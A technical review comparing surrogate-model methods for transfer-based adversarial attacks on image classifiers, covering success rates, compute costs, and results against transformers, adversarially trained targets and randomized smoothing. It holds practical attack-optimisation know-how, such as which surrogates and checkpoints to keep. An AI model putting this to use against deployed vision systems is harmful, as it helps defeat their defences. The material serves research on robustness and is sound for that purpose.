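$$r_w\,\Big\lVert\frac1N\sum_i\nabla_wL_i\Big\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_x\,\frac1N\sum_i\lVert\nabla_{x_i}L_i\rVert .$$

In a well-trained network, the weight gradients of different images largely cancel, so the first penalty can be small even if the network is sensitive on every image. The input gradients cannot cancel because each image has its own perturbation. A transfer attack also works on one image at a time and follows input gradients, which the second penalty changes directly.

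These results weaken the Bayesian explanation of the method's success. The weight term is the part that Li and colleagues derived from a distribution over weights, and it adds little once the input term is present. Sampling weights may still matter, but the table doesn't test this, because every cell includes sampling and only the training varies.

### Resemblance to adversarial training

Li and colleagues remark that the input term resembles adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. With γ = 1 and no weight term, the update would be the gradient at the images x_i + e_i*, which is single-step adversarial training with an L2 budget of r_x. Their main setting, r_x = 1, is mild, since changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12.2. Larger radii lowered attack success on ordinary targets but raised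 it on adversarially trained ones, which is consistent with this resemblance.

If robustness to small image changes is what makes a surrogate effective, other ways of producing that robustness should also work. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark by the same team, supports this. It compares several versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates against nine varied ImageNet targets, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. These include RFA, which is adversarially trained, and DRA, which is fine-tuned so that following its gradients moves an image away from the distribution of ordinary images of its class. The benchmark reports the targets' accuracy on images that they all classified correctly before the attack, so the success rates below are 100% minus that accuracy.

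| ResNet-50 surrogate | I-FGSM | Attack with random image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| *LGV* | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| Bayesian fine-tuning, weights only | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |

Under plain I-FGSM, the adversarially trained network beat the weight-only Bayesian surrogate by 16 points. The order reversed under the attack in the last column, which uses momentum, resizes, shifts and adds noise to the image, and drops random patches of the perturbation. The random image changes probably provide much of the smoothness that RFA and DRA obtain through training, and the surrogate's remaining contribution is variety in its weights. Under this attack, the weight-only method's lead over an ordinary ResNet-50 shrank from 24.4 points to 8.6, and its lead over *LGV* from 11.4 to 4.7.

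Two other comparisons with DRA agree with the I-FGSM column. On the follow-up's ten targets, DRA averaged 62.03%, the weight-only method 56.06%, and the version with the input term 75.20%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DRA averaged 86.4%. The weight-only method averaged 74.1%, the best of the ensemble attacks, while an ensemble of four ordinary networks averaged 66.8%. Defended targets account for much of the gap between DRA and the weight-only method. On the eight normally trained networks, which include the surrogates, DRA averaged 89.0% and the weight-only method 84.9%.

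### The cost of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues describe the time complexity of fine-tuning as "just as normal", which is true of how it scales. However, each training step needs two gradients instead of one: the ordinary gradient and the shifted one. The input term adds a third, but finding e_i* needs no separate calculation because the first backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

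Ten epochs with both terms therefore take about as much computation as 30 epochs of ordinary training. In the 2020 experiments, training one ResNet-50 took 130 epochs and a full cSGLD run took 225. An attacker who can download a pretrained network only has to fine-tune it. With the weight term alone, the fine-tuning takes the equivalent of 20 epochs, less than a tenth of the cSGLD run.

The attack itself takes more compute than I-FGSM on one network, which needs one gradient per step. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues set M = S = 5, so each step needs 25 gradients, from five networks with five noisy images each.

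| Attack of 50 steps | Gradients per step | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, one network | 1 | 50 |
| Five weight samples | 5 | 250 |
| Five weight samples and five noisy images | 25 | 1,250 |

For the 5,000 test images, this takes 6.25 million passes instead of 250,000. Fine-tuning with both terms takes about 38 million, so the attack requires more passes than fine-tuning beyond about 31,000 images.

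The extra passes also affect the comparisons with other attacks. In the follow-up, Li and colleagues gave *LGV* five networks per step but ran other competitors with their official settings, several of which use one gradient per step. The same team warned against such comparisons in their benchmark, where they tested three attacks that average gradients over many random versions of an image, one of them with 20 gradients per step. Simple baselines with the same kind of random changes and the same number of gradients did better than all three. The team concluded that most of the benefit may have come from the averaging rather than the mechanism each attack was named for.

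### The number of samples per step

In both papers, attack success rose with the number of weight samples. In the follow-up, using more noisy images also helped, with or without fine-tuning. Li and colleagues present these results as plots, which show the direction of the effect but not exactly how much each additional sample helps.

The formula for the attack suggests a cheaper arrangement. It uses the same five noise images for all five networks. Let A be the variance of the gradient that comes from the choice of network, B the variance from the noise image, and C the variance from their combination. The averaged gradient then has variance

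$$\frac{A}{M}+\frac{B}{S}+\frac{C}{MS}.$$

If the attack instead drew a new network and a new noise image for each of the 25 gradients, the variance would be (A + B + C)/25. With A = B = 1 and C = 0, it would fall from 0.40 to 0.08 without additional backward passes. The attacker would generate 25 sets of weights per step instead of five, but this takes little computation if the batch-normalization statistics do not need to be refreshed. The benefit would be smaller over a whole attack, since new draws at later steps already average out some of the variation.

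The gains can be modest under other settings. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) added the weight-only method to a ten-step PGD attack from a ResNet-50. Average success on ten targets rose from 13.4% to 16.4%, and two-thirds of that increase came from a single target, MobileNet. In another test, with momentum and random resizing, the method raised the average from 39.53% to 43.86%. Time per image barely changed, from 0.347 to 0.348 seconds, while memory use rose from 399 to 992 megabytes. Five gradients per step would normally take noticeably longer than one, so the attack probably did not average over several networks the way Li and colleagues did. The experiment also included three adversarially trained targets and three transformers, which are harder to fool.

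### Changing the weights during the attack

Liu and colleagues propose BMAT, which adjusts the surrogate for each batch of images under attack. Its first phase changes the image to raise the loss while changing the weights to lower it, with a penalty that keeps the network accurate on the unmodified image. BMAT resets the weights to their pretrained values before each new round. It uses the outcome to choose a better starting perturbation for an ordinary attack, and a fuller version also keeps adjusting the weights during that attack.

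BMAT needs a second model to evaluate each starting perturbation, either another architecture or a weight-sampled version of the same ResNet-50. With momentum and random resizing, the fuller version reached 49.25% using the weight-sampled ResNet-50, and a version using Inception-v3 reached 49.37%. Weight samples of the original network were therefore nearly as useful here as a different architecture, although the Inception-v3 version did not keep adjusting the weights in the second phase. BMAT took about 1.6 seconds per image, more than four times as long as the attack without it.

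## Weight samples and independently trained networks at equal compute

An attacker with enough computation for a cSGLD run could train ordinary networks instead, so the value of weight samples depends on how many independently trained networks it takes to match them. Gubri and colleagues call this number the Transferability-Deep Ensemble Equivalent (T-DEE).

### Measuring a surrogate in independent networks

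A surrogate's T-DEE is the number of networks a deep ensemble would need to match its transfer success rate. It was estimated by attacking ensembles of up to 15 networks and interpolating linearly between the two sizes whose rates were just below and just above the surrogate's. The table shows I-FGSM results on ImageNet, with ResNet-50s as both surrogates and target. Every attack took 50 backward passes per image.

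| Surrogate | Training epochs | L∞ success | L2 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 130 | 57.79% | 64.95% |
| Two networks | 260 | 74.25% | 80.39% |
| cSGLD, 15 samples | 225 | 90.77% | 94.41% |
| Five networks | 650 | 92.81% | 94.53% |
| Fifteen networks | 1,950 | 98.28% | 98.51% |

In the L∞ attack, cSGLD had a T-DEE of 4.34. An ordinary network took 130 epochs and the cSGLD run took 225, so the ratio of training costs is

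$$\frac{4.34\times130}{225}=2.51 .$$

Success rates can also be compared at equal training compute. In 225 epochs, an attacker could train 1.73 ordinary networks, for which interpolation gives a success rate of about 70%. cSGLD's advantage at equal compute is therefore about 21 points, compared with 33 points over a single network.

The training-compute ratio was similar for MI-FGSM (2.53) and PGD (2.56). It rose to 3.46 for FGSM, but this single-step attack uses every network once. cSGLD therefore needed 15 backward passes per image, while an equally successful deep ensemble needed about six. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a cSGLD run takes as many epochs as training one ordinary network, so the ratio equals the T-DEE. For I-FGSM in the L∞ norm, the ratio was 3.76 on CIFAR-10 and 3.42 on MNIST.

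T-DEE uses deep ensembles as the standard because, if the attacker copies the owner's training procedure, each network is an exact draw from the target's distribution. The measure requires the success rate to rise with the number of networks, but for single-step L2 attacks on MNIST it fell from 8.62% with one network to 7.52% with 15. Where adding networks barely raises the success rate, a small difference in success becomes a large difference in T-DEE. For single-step L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, going from five networks to 15 added only 7.2 percentage points, so one point corresponded to about 1.4 networks. Most L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST gave cSGLD a T-DEE above 15, but vanished gradients had weakened the ordinary networks in those tests.

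The compute ratio also assumes that the attacker has to train the networks. An attacker who can download five independently trained networks spends no compute on training.

Deep ensembles keep improving as they grow. Going from five networks to 15 cut the failure rate of the L∞ attack on ImageNet from 7.2% to 1.7%. On CIFAR-10, the failure rate fell from 22.4% with one network to 5.2% with five and 2.2% with 15. The gain was smaller for fully connected networks on MNIST, where the failure rate fell from 65.5% with one network to 54.8% with 15.

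### Two figures for the computation saved

The abstract of the 2022 version of Gubri and colleagues' paper reports a larger saving in training computation than the results support. It gives a reduction from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops, where an exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The body of the paper gives a reduction from 5.92 to 2.36 exaflops, which agrees with the ratio of 2.51.

The larger figure probably comes from charging each ordinary network for 225 epochs instead of 130. The abstract mentions a success rate of 94%, which matches the L2 attack, where the T-DEE was 4.91. Multiplying 4.91 by 2.36 gives 11.6. With the correct number of epochs, the deep ensemble costs

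$$4.91\times\frac{130}{225}\times2.36\approx6.7\ \text{exaflops}.$$

The saving in the L2 attack is therefore a factor of 2.8, not 4.9. Gubri's thesis repeats the figure of 11.6.

The absolute compute figures may also be too low. A total of 2.36 exaflops over 225 passes through 1.28 million images is about 8.2 billion operations per image per pass. A ResNet-50 needs about that many for the forward pass alone, so the measurement probably excludes the backward pass. This would not change the ratio between cSGLD and the deep ensemble, since it would affect both equally.

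### cSGLD's advantage on other architectures

The published T-DEE values cover only one architecture per dataset. In an appendix, Gubri and colleagues report transfer between networks of the same architecture for four more CIFAR-10 architectures. The table shows the results for the L∞ attack. They come from a separate experiment, so the PreResNet-110 rates differ slightly from those given earlier.

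| Architecture of surrogate and target | One network, 300 epochs | cSGLD, 300 epochs | Four networks, 1,200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 72.73% | 88.70% | 91.98% |
| PreResNet-164 | 71.76% | 87.74% | 92.22% |
| WideResNet | 60.84% | 68.43% | 83.24% |
| VGG-16 | 38.35% | 42.91% | 70.89% |
| VGG-19 | 48.60% | 38.72% | 65.64% |

Interpolating between one and four networks gives a T-DEE of about 3.5 for PreResNet-110, 2.0 for WideResNet and 1.4 for VGG-16. For VGG-19 it is below one, because a single ordinary network did better than cSGLD with the same number of epochs. The same happened on ImageNet with MNASNet, a small network designed for mobile phones. Adversarial examples made on one ordinary MNASNet fooled another 29.19% of the time, compared with 25.27% for those made with cSGLD.

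Differences in the training procedure may explain the VGG results. The VGG targets classified only about 84% of test images correctly, compared with 93% for the PreResNets, so the common training settings seem to have suited the VGGs poorly. The ordinary surrogates were trained with the same settings, including the Adam optimizer, and probably had similar weaknesses to the targets. cSGLD used a different optimizer and learning-rate schedule. If this explanation is right, cSGLD loses its advantage when its samples come from a very different distribution than the target's weights.

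### Held-out architectures

Gubri and colleagues tested transfer to an unknown architecture by holding out one of five architectures as the target and using the other four as the surrogate. At each step, the attack averaged one gradient from each surrogate architecture. On ImageNet, they shortened cSGLD to three cycles, or 135 epochs per architecture, and trained the ordinary networks for the same time. The two methods therefore used equal compute for both training and the attack.

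In the L∞ attack on a held-out ResNet-50, success rose from 69.65% with ordinary networks to 92.21% with cSGLD. A second experiment attacks the other four targets using only a ResNet-50 surrogate, which separates the effect of weight samples from that of extra architectures.

| Held-out target | ResNet-50, one network | ResNet-50, cSGLD | Four architectures, one network each | Four architectures, cSGLD |
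|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.17% | 65.21% | 69.01% | 89.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.37% | 61.54% | 61.00% | 90.86% |
| MNASNet | 22.60% | 51.75% | 82.25% | 95.85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.59% | 31.11% | 49.71% | 79.40% |
| Average | 22.7% | 52.4% | 65.5% | 89.0% |

On DenseNet-121, cSGLD samples of one architecture did as well as single networks of four architectures, with a quarter of the training and a quarter of the gradients. On the two mobile architectures, adding architectures helped much more than adding weight samples. Similarity between architectures partly explains this, since adversarial examples from one EfficientNet-B0 alone fooled MNASNet 60.14% of the time. Combining weight samples with multiple architectures gave the best result on every target.

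On CIFAR-10, the comparison also included four ordinary networks per architecture, which took four times as many training epochs as cSGLD.

| Held-out target, L∞ attack | One network per architecture | cSGLD | Four networks per architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | 87.02% | 96.38% | 96.50% |
| PreResNet-164 | 88.86% | 96.51% | 97.01% |
| VGG-16 | 44.99% | 49.19% | 59.80% |
| VGG-19 | 45.55% | 45.17% | 59.08% |
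| WideResNet | 74.84% | 84.75% | 89.23% |
| Training epochs, four architectures | 1,200 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

Four networks per architecture beat cSGLD on all five targets. The difference was at most half a point on the PreResNets, where the surrogate contained the other PreResNet, but more than ten points on the VGGs. In the L2 attack, cSGLD did better on all five targets, probably because vanished gradients limited the ordinary networks. The ImageNet experiment didn't compare cSGLD with several networks per architecture, so it doesn't show how many would match cSGLD on an unknown architecture.

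### Six ways to train a surrogate

Gubri and colleagues also compared cSGLD and deep ensembles with four other training techniques. They attacked networks with the same architecture as the surrogate and ran each attack once.

| Technique | Source of the networks | Epochs on CIFAR-10 | Epochs on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Separate training runs | 300 per network | 130 per network |
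| cSGLD | Samples around several solutions | 50 per cycle | 45 per cycle |
| Snapshot ensemble | One network from each long learning-rate cycle | 40 per network | 45 per network |
| Fast Geometric Ensembling | One network from each short cycle around a trained network | 160, then 4 per network | 130, then 2 per network |
| SWAG | A Gaussian fitted to checkpoints | 160, then 140 in all | 130, then 10 in all |
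| Variational inference | A Gaussian trained directly | 300, then 100 in all | 130, then 45 in all |

The variational inference used here gives each weight its own mean and variance, with no correlations between weights. Training adjusts both, so the data determine how much noise each weight can tolerate. To prevent underfitting, Gubri and colleagues started from a trained network and gradually changed the coefficient of the KL term, which keeps the Gaussian close to the prior.

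Variational inference did worse than a deep ensemble in both success rate and efficiency in the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, but better in the L2 attack and on ImageNet. On MNIST, it was a very poor surrogate. In the L∞ attack between fully connected networks with two hidden layers, it succeeded 3.18% of the time, compared with 34.01% for one ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, adding networks brought only erratic gains after six cSGLD cycles, seven snapshots or 35 networks from Fast Geometric Ensembling. These took 300, 280 and 300 epochs respectively, about as much compute as training one ordinary network. Gubri and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the networks, as they do for SWAG's samples, and suggest combining several runs. Deep ensembles, whose members are trained independently, kept improving well beyond that point.

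### Single solutions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Fast Geometric Ensembling and SWAG, which stay around one solution, did well on CIFAR-10 but fell behind on ImageNet. Gubri and colleagues suggest that ImageNet solutions are less well connected. Fast Geometric Ensembling grew out of the finding that a path of low loss can join two independently trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

However, the training settings also differed between the datasets, and the weights of the ImageNet networks may have stayed too close together. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. SWAG took about 50,000 steps on each dataset, but its learning rate was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet, so this measure was about 11 times as large on CIFAR-10. For Fast Geometric Ensembling, the measure between one saved network and the next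 was about eight times as large on CIFAR-10.

The *LGV* results support this explanation. The *LGV* checkpoints also came from around one ImageNet solution, but with a much higher learning rate, and they fooled another ResNet-50 95.5% of the time in the L∞ attack. That is more often than cSGLD or five independent networks did in the earlier paper. The test images differed, but those in the *LGV* experiments seem to have been harder, since one ordinary network succeeded only 45.3% of the time on them, compared with 57.79% before. *LGV* therefore probably has a T-DEE above five. It needs 140 epochs, including the original training, while five networks need 650.

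### One fine-tuned architecture against four ordinary ones

In 2023, Li and colleagues attacked seven convolutional ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and compared their fine-tuned ResNet-50 with an ensemble of a ResNet-50, an Inception-v3, a MobileNet and an MNASNet. They also tested stochastic variance reduced ensemble (SVRE), which reduces the variance between the gradients of different networks. The averages below for the original ResNet-50 and *LGV* come from their results for the same seven targets.

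| Surrogate | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 26.8% |
| Four architectures, ordinary ensemble | 46.58% |
| Four architectures, SVRE | 57.52% |
| *LGV*, one ResNet-50 | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 with SWAG | 92.21% |
| The same plus MobileNet, ordinary ensemble | 93.11% |
| The same plus MobileNet, SVRE | 93.69% |

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 clearly beat this particular ensemble, but several things differed besides the source of the weights:

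- **Training:** Only the ResNet-50 had ten epochs of Bayesian fine-tuning.
- **Number of networks:** The Bayesian attack could draw new networks at every step, while the ensemble always used the same four.
- **Gradients per step:** The ordinary ensemble needs four, while the Bayesian attack may have used five.
- **Choice of architectures:** Most of the targets resemble a ResNet more than a small mobile network. In the tests by Gubri and colleagues, one MNASNet fooled ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121 only 5% to 8% of the time.

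The *LGV* result suggests that further training matters a great deal. *LGV* uses the ordinary loss and a single architecture, yet it beat the ordinary four-network ensemble by more than 25 points. A fairer test would fine-tune all four architectures the same way, or compare the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with several independently trained ResNet-50s. In a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the Bayesian method beat an ordinary ensemble of four networks by only 7.3 points.

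Adding MobileNet raised the average by only 0.9 points, or 1.5 with SVRE. Five of the seven targets already had success rates above 94%, so there was little room for improvement on those. But the gain was also small on PNASNet, the hardest target, where the rate rose from 77.60% to 79.72%, or 80.25% with SVRE. MobileNet therefore added little, though a different second architecture might help more.

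The experiments with held-out architectures, however, suggest that other architectures are still useful even with good weight samples. Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned ResNet-50 only with the cSGLD results for samples of one architecture. The four-architecture cSGLD surrogate beat the ResNet-50 on all four shared targets, by between 10 and 19 points. This was not an equal-compute comparison, because the larger surrogate took 540 epochs of training.

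### Checkpoints from five architectures

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of variety in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*. They fine-tuned five pretrained networks for 40 epochs each, saving a checkpoint after every epoch. The networks were a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T (a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers), a ViT-B, and two networks trained to resist adversarial examples. As in *LGV*, high constant learning rates kept the checkpoints different from one another.

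The DRAP attack uses each of the 200 checkpoints for one update. After the first 25 updates, it also searches for a flat region of the loss. For each remaining update, it first takes five small steps that make the adversarial example less effective on the current checkpoint. It then computes the gradient at the weakened image and uses it to update the adversarial example from before those five steps. With this search, the attack takes 1,075 backward passes per image.

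Zheng and colleagues tested 1,000 images on 31 targets, about half of them adversarially trained, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Surrogate and attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Five pretrained networks, I-FGSM | 22.2% |
| Five pretrained networks, MI-FGSM | 30.1% |
| Five pretrained networks, SIA | 45.1% |
| 200 checkpoints, no search for flatness | 43.6% |
| 200 checkpoints, full DRAP | 46.2% |

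The search for flatness added only 2.6 points, so DRAP keeps most of its advantage over I-FGSM without it. Part of the remaining advantage comes from momentum, which I-FGSM lacks. MI-FGSM does use momentum, and DRAP without the search still beats it by 13.5 points. DRAP without the search took 200 backward passes, while I-FGSM on five networks took 1,000, so the checkpoints improved transfer with much less computation during the attack.

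SIA, which randomly transforms different regions of the image and uses no weight samples, came within about a point of DRAP and did better on the normally trained targets. Varying the image can therefore provide much of the benefit of varying the weights, at least when the attacker already has five different networks.

Zheng and colleagues found that success kept rising as they increased the number of checkpoints per architecture to 40. Each additional checkpoint also added attack steps, so the increase reflects both changes. To separate the two effects, they tested versions without checkpoints at two step counts, and these versions did worse.

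They then removed one type of network at a time. Without the two normally trained convolutional networks, success on targets of that type fell from 80.3% to 47.8%. Without the normally trained transformer, success on similar targets fell from 42.6% to 35.2%. Removing only half the checkpoints of one type made little difference. An attacker with limited storage would therefore do better to keep a few checkpoints of every type than many of one. A single ConvNeXt-T worked about as well as a convolutional network and a transformer together.

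Their theory supports using more surrogates but doesn't tell an attacker how many are enough. It bounds the target's average loss by the loss on the surrogates near the adversarial example, plus a penalty for the difference between surrogates and targets and a term for having only K surrogates. The main part of that last term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac d2\log\!\big(1+\gamma^2/\rho^2\big)}{2(K-1)}},$$

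where d is the number of pixel values, γ the perturbation budget and ρ the size of the region searched for flatness. With images of 299 × 299 pixels, K = 200 and ρ = γ, it is about 15. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound says nothing until this term falls below 1, which would take more than 46,000 networks. The measured success rates are therefore a better guide to the number of surrogates than the bound.

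Counting backward passes also leaves out DRAP's storage requirements. The attacker has to store 40 copies of each network, although only one has to be in memory at a time. DRAP's peak GPU memory was 42% lower than that of MI-FGSM on all five networks.

### Preparation cost, attack cost and gain

The table below gives the compute used for untargeted ImageNet attacks. Preparation compute is measured in epochs of ordinary training and excludes the original training for methods that start from pretrained networks. Success rates are directly comparable only between rows with the same starting rate and targets, because the experiments used different images, budgets and networks. For Bayesian fine-tuning with weight samples only, the attack compute assumes five samples per step.

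| Method | Preparation | Backward passes per image | Success before and after | Targets and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost Networks | none | 10 | 16.3% → 23.4% | Unseen networks, 8/255 |
| Isotropic noise | 1.7 epochs | 50 | 45.3% → 60.6% | ResNet-50, 4/255 |
| *LGV* checkpoints | 10 epochs | 50 | 45.3% → 95.5% | ResNet-50, 4/255 |
| cSGLD | 225 epochs from scratch | 50 | 57.8% → 90.8% | ResNet-50, 4/255 |
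| Five independent networks | 650 epochs from scratch | 50 | 57.8% → 92.8% | ResNet-50, 4/255 |
| Fifteen independent networks | 1,950 epochs from scratch | 50 | 57.8% → 98.3% | ResNet-50, 4/255 |
| Four architectures, one network each | 540 epochs from scratch | 200 | 22.7% → 65.5% | Four held-out architectures, 4/255 |
| Four architectures, cSGLD | 540 epochs from scratch | 200 | 22.7% → 89.0% | Four held-out architectures, 4/255 |
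| Bayesian fine-tuning with SWAG | 20 epochs | 250 | 27.7% → 91.3% | Ten convolutional networks, 8/255 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning with SWAG and image noise | 30 epochs | 1,250 | 20.5% → 75.2% | Ten networks, including transformers, 8/255 |
| DRAP | at least 200 epochs | 1,075 | 22.2% → 46.2% | 31 networks, about half adversarially trained, 4/255 |

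## Results on other targets and in combination with other attacks

The success rate of Bayesian fine-tuning depends heavily on the target models. With weight samples alone, it averaged 91.33% on the ten convolutional targets in the first paper by Li and colleagues, but only 56.06% on the ten targets in their follow-up. Both tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate, I-FGSM and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

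### Transformers and other newer architectures

VGG-19, Inception-v3, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 appear in both sets of targets. Their average was 91.5% in the first paper and 94.1% in the follow-up, so the attack did not get weaker. The drop comes from the other six targets: four vision transformers, an MLP-Mixer and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-B. The table gives the follow-up's results.

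| Target | Original ResNet-50 | Noise in weights and images, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, weight samples only | Fine-tuned, weight samples and image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older convolutional networks | 37.3% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 98.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 15.16% | 45.44% | 52.82% | 64.28% |
| ViT-B | 6.50% | 29.20% | 24.04% | 58.20% |
| DeiT-B | 5.68% | 26.32% | 17.88% | 51.66% |
| Swin-B | 8.24% | 31.36% | 24.84% | 49.26% |
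| BEiT-B | 7.24% | 36.74% | 33.60% | 73.98% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 12.76% | 39.32% | 31.04% | 61.04% |

Fine-tuning for image noise and adding that noise during the attack raised the average on the six newer targets from 30.7% to 59.7%. The four older networks had little room for improvement, so the newer targets account for about 17 of the 19 points gained in the overall average.

The second and third result columns have nearly the same average over all ten targets (56.39% and 56.06%), but fine-tuning with weight samples did better on all five convolutional networks, while image noise without fine-tuning did better on all four transformers and the MLP-Mixer. One possible reason is that different weight settings of a ResNet-50 mostly reproduce the differences between convolutional networks, whereas a perturbation that survives image noise relies less on exact pixel values, which should help against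 any architecture.

A single FGSM step on the fully fine-tuned surrogate also transferred well, averaging 52.38% on the ten targets, compared with 20.47% for 50 steps of I-FGSM on the original network. The single step takes 25 backward passes, half as many as the 50 I-FGSM steps.

In the first paper, the weight-only method reached rates similar to those in the follow-up on ViT-B (21.66%), Swin-B (21.84%) and BEiT (29.78%), but it reached 43.53% on DeiT-B, compared with 17.88% in the follow-up. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have used different versions of DeiT-B in the two papers.

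Both Bayesian papers used a ResNet-50 surrogate for their main ImageNet results, which may also limit transfer to transformers. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues found that transformers were generally better surrogates than older convolutional networks for attacks that change how the gradient is computed. Sampling weights around a transformer might therefore work better.

### Adversarially trained targets

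The gains almost disappear on targets trained on adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255, the follow-up's weight-only method had an average success rate of 11.12% on five such targets, and the version with image noise averaged 13.33%. All rates were below 9% on the three most robust of the five, a ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a ViT-B.

Some of these successes may be images that the defended targets misclassify even without an attack. Li and colleagues chose test images that the normally trained networks classified correctly, but they do not mention removing those that the defended targets misclassified. The difference between two attacks' success rates on the same images is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

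The first paper's results suggest the same caution. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the weight-only method had a success rate of 11.02%, compared with 9.26% for I-FGSM on the original surrogate. On a similarly trained DeiT-S, the rates were 12.02% and 10.68%. The gain was much larger on an EfficientNet, from 9.48% to 67.05%, but that model was probably trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images and gives much less protection than standard adversarial training.

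A larger input term during fine-tuning helps against defended targets. With an image radius of 5 instead of 1, average success rose to between 18.48% and 20.47%, depending on the weight radius. An image radius of 10 gave up to 22.72%, but much lower success on ordinary targets. Without the input term, the weight term raised success on the defended targets only from 10.86% to 11.48% at most, and at an image radius of 5 it lowered success.

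This fits the idea that the target's weights are a draw from the distribution its training produces. Adversarial training changes the training images and therefore the distribution, so samples around an ordinary ResNet-50 come from the wrong one. Gubri and colleagues left these targets to future work and suggested that adversarial training might be an effective countermeasure if it produces a very different weight distribution. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, that adversarial examples transfer better between models trained with the same strategy.

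An attacker could instead start from a defended surrogate, but it is unclear how robust that surrogate should be. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models. The researchers ranked the models by robustness, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used each as the surrogate for nine attacks on the other models. For every attack, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a moderate effect remains possible.

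### A target protected by randomized smoothing

Adding image noise to the attack made a much larger difference against randomized smoothing. This defence classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common class. Against a smoothed ResNet-50, the weight-only method succeeded 26.76% of the time, while the version with image noise succeeded 85.04% of the time.

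Li and colleagues do not state the budget for this test. The tables in the same paper use 8/255, but the first paper's test on a smoothed ResNet-50 used 16/255. In that earlier test, the weight-only method reached 29.25%, compared with 17.64% for *LGV* and 9.74% for I-FGSM. The follow-up's weight-only rate is so close to 29.25% that it probably used 16/255 as well. If so, its 85.04% is not directly comparable with the 13.33% on adversarially trained targets, because the attack could change each pixel value by twice as much. But the larger budget cannot explain the whole contrast, because image noise added 58 points against smoothing and only two against adversarial training, and each comparison presumably kept its budget fixed.

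Smoothing comes with a guarantee, but it covers only small changes. Suppose the most common class has probability p under noise with standard deviation s. No change with an L2 length below

$$R=s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of about 12.2, and 16/255 allows about 24.3. Both are far outside the guaranteed radius.

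The two defences also prepare a network for different changes to an image. Noise with s = 0.25 typically moves an image by only 0.25 along any one direction, because it spreads over about 150,000 directions. Training on noisy images therefore does little to prepare a network for a movement of 12 or 24 along the direction an attacker chooses. Adversarial training finds a harmful direction and moves the image along it, by up to about 6.1 with a training budget of 4/255.

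Smoothing is good at drowning out perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. The input term and the noisy copies used in the attack favour perturbations that still work when the image is noisy, which removes this advantage. This explanation is inferred from how the methods work, since Li and colleagues report only the two success rates. They also tested only one smoothed network, so the result may not hold for other noise levels.

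### Adding other techniques to cSGLD

Gubri and colleagues combined cSGLD with momentum, Ghost Networks, input diversity and the skip gradient method, none of which requires changing how the surrogate is trained. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and the skip gradient method gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections.

For a residual block that adds F(z) to its input z, the skip gradient method replaces the usual backward calculation with

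$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\Big(I+\gamma\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{out}}},\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where z_out is the block's output. The ordinary gradient has γ = 1.

The surrogates were one ordinary ResNet-50 and a cSGLD run of the same architecture, each trained for 135 epochs. The table gives averages over five targets: ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0.

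| Technique added to I-FGSM | L∞, one network | L∞, cSGLD | L2, one network | L2, cSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 57.6% | 34.4% | 66.2% |
| Input diversity | 54.2% | 76.3% | 63.6% | 84.1% |
| Skip gradient method | 46.7% | 68.1% | 45.9% | 69.3% |
| Ghost Networks | 39.0% | 66.7% | 50.9% | 76.9% |
| Momentum | 33.1% | 62.5% | 31.2% | 61.9% |
| Input diversity and momentum | 60.9% | 82.1% | 59.7% | 81.8% |

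Every technique worked better with cSGLD than with one network. But in the L∞ attack, input diversity and momentum on one ordinary network beat cSGLD alone on four of the five targets, without changing training or adding backward passes.

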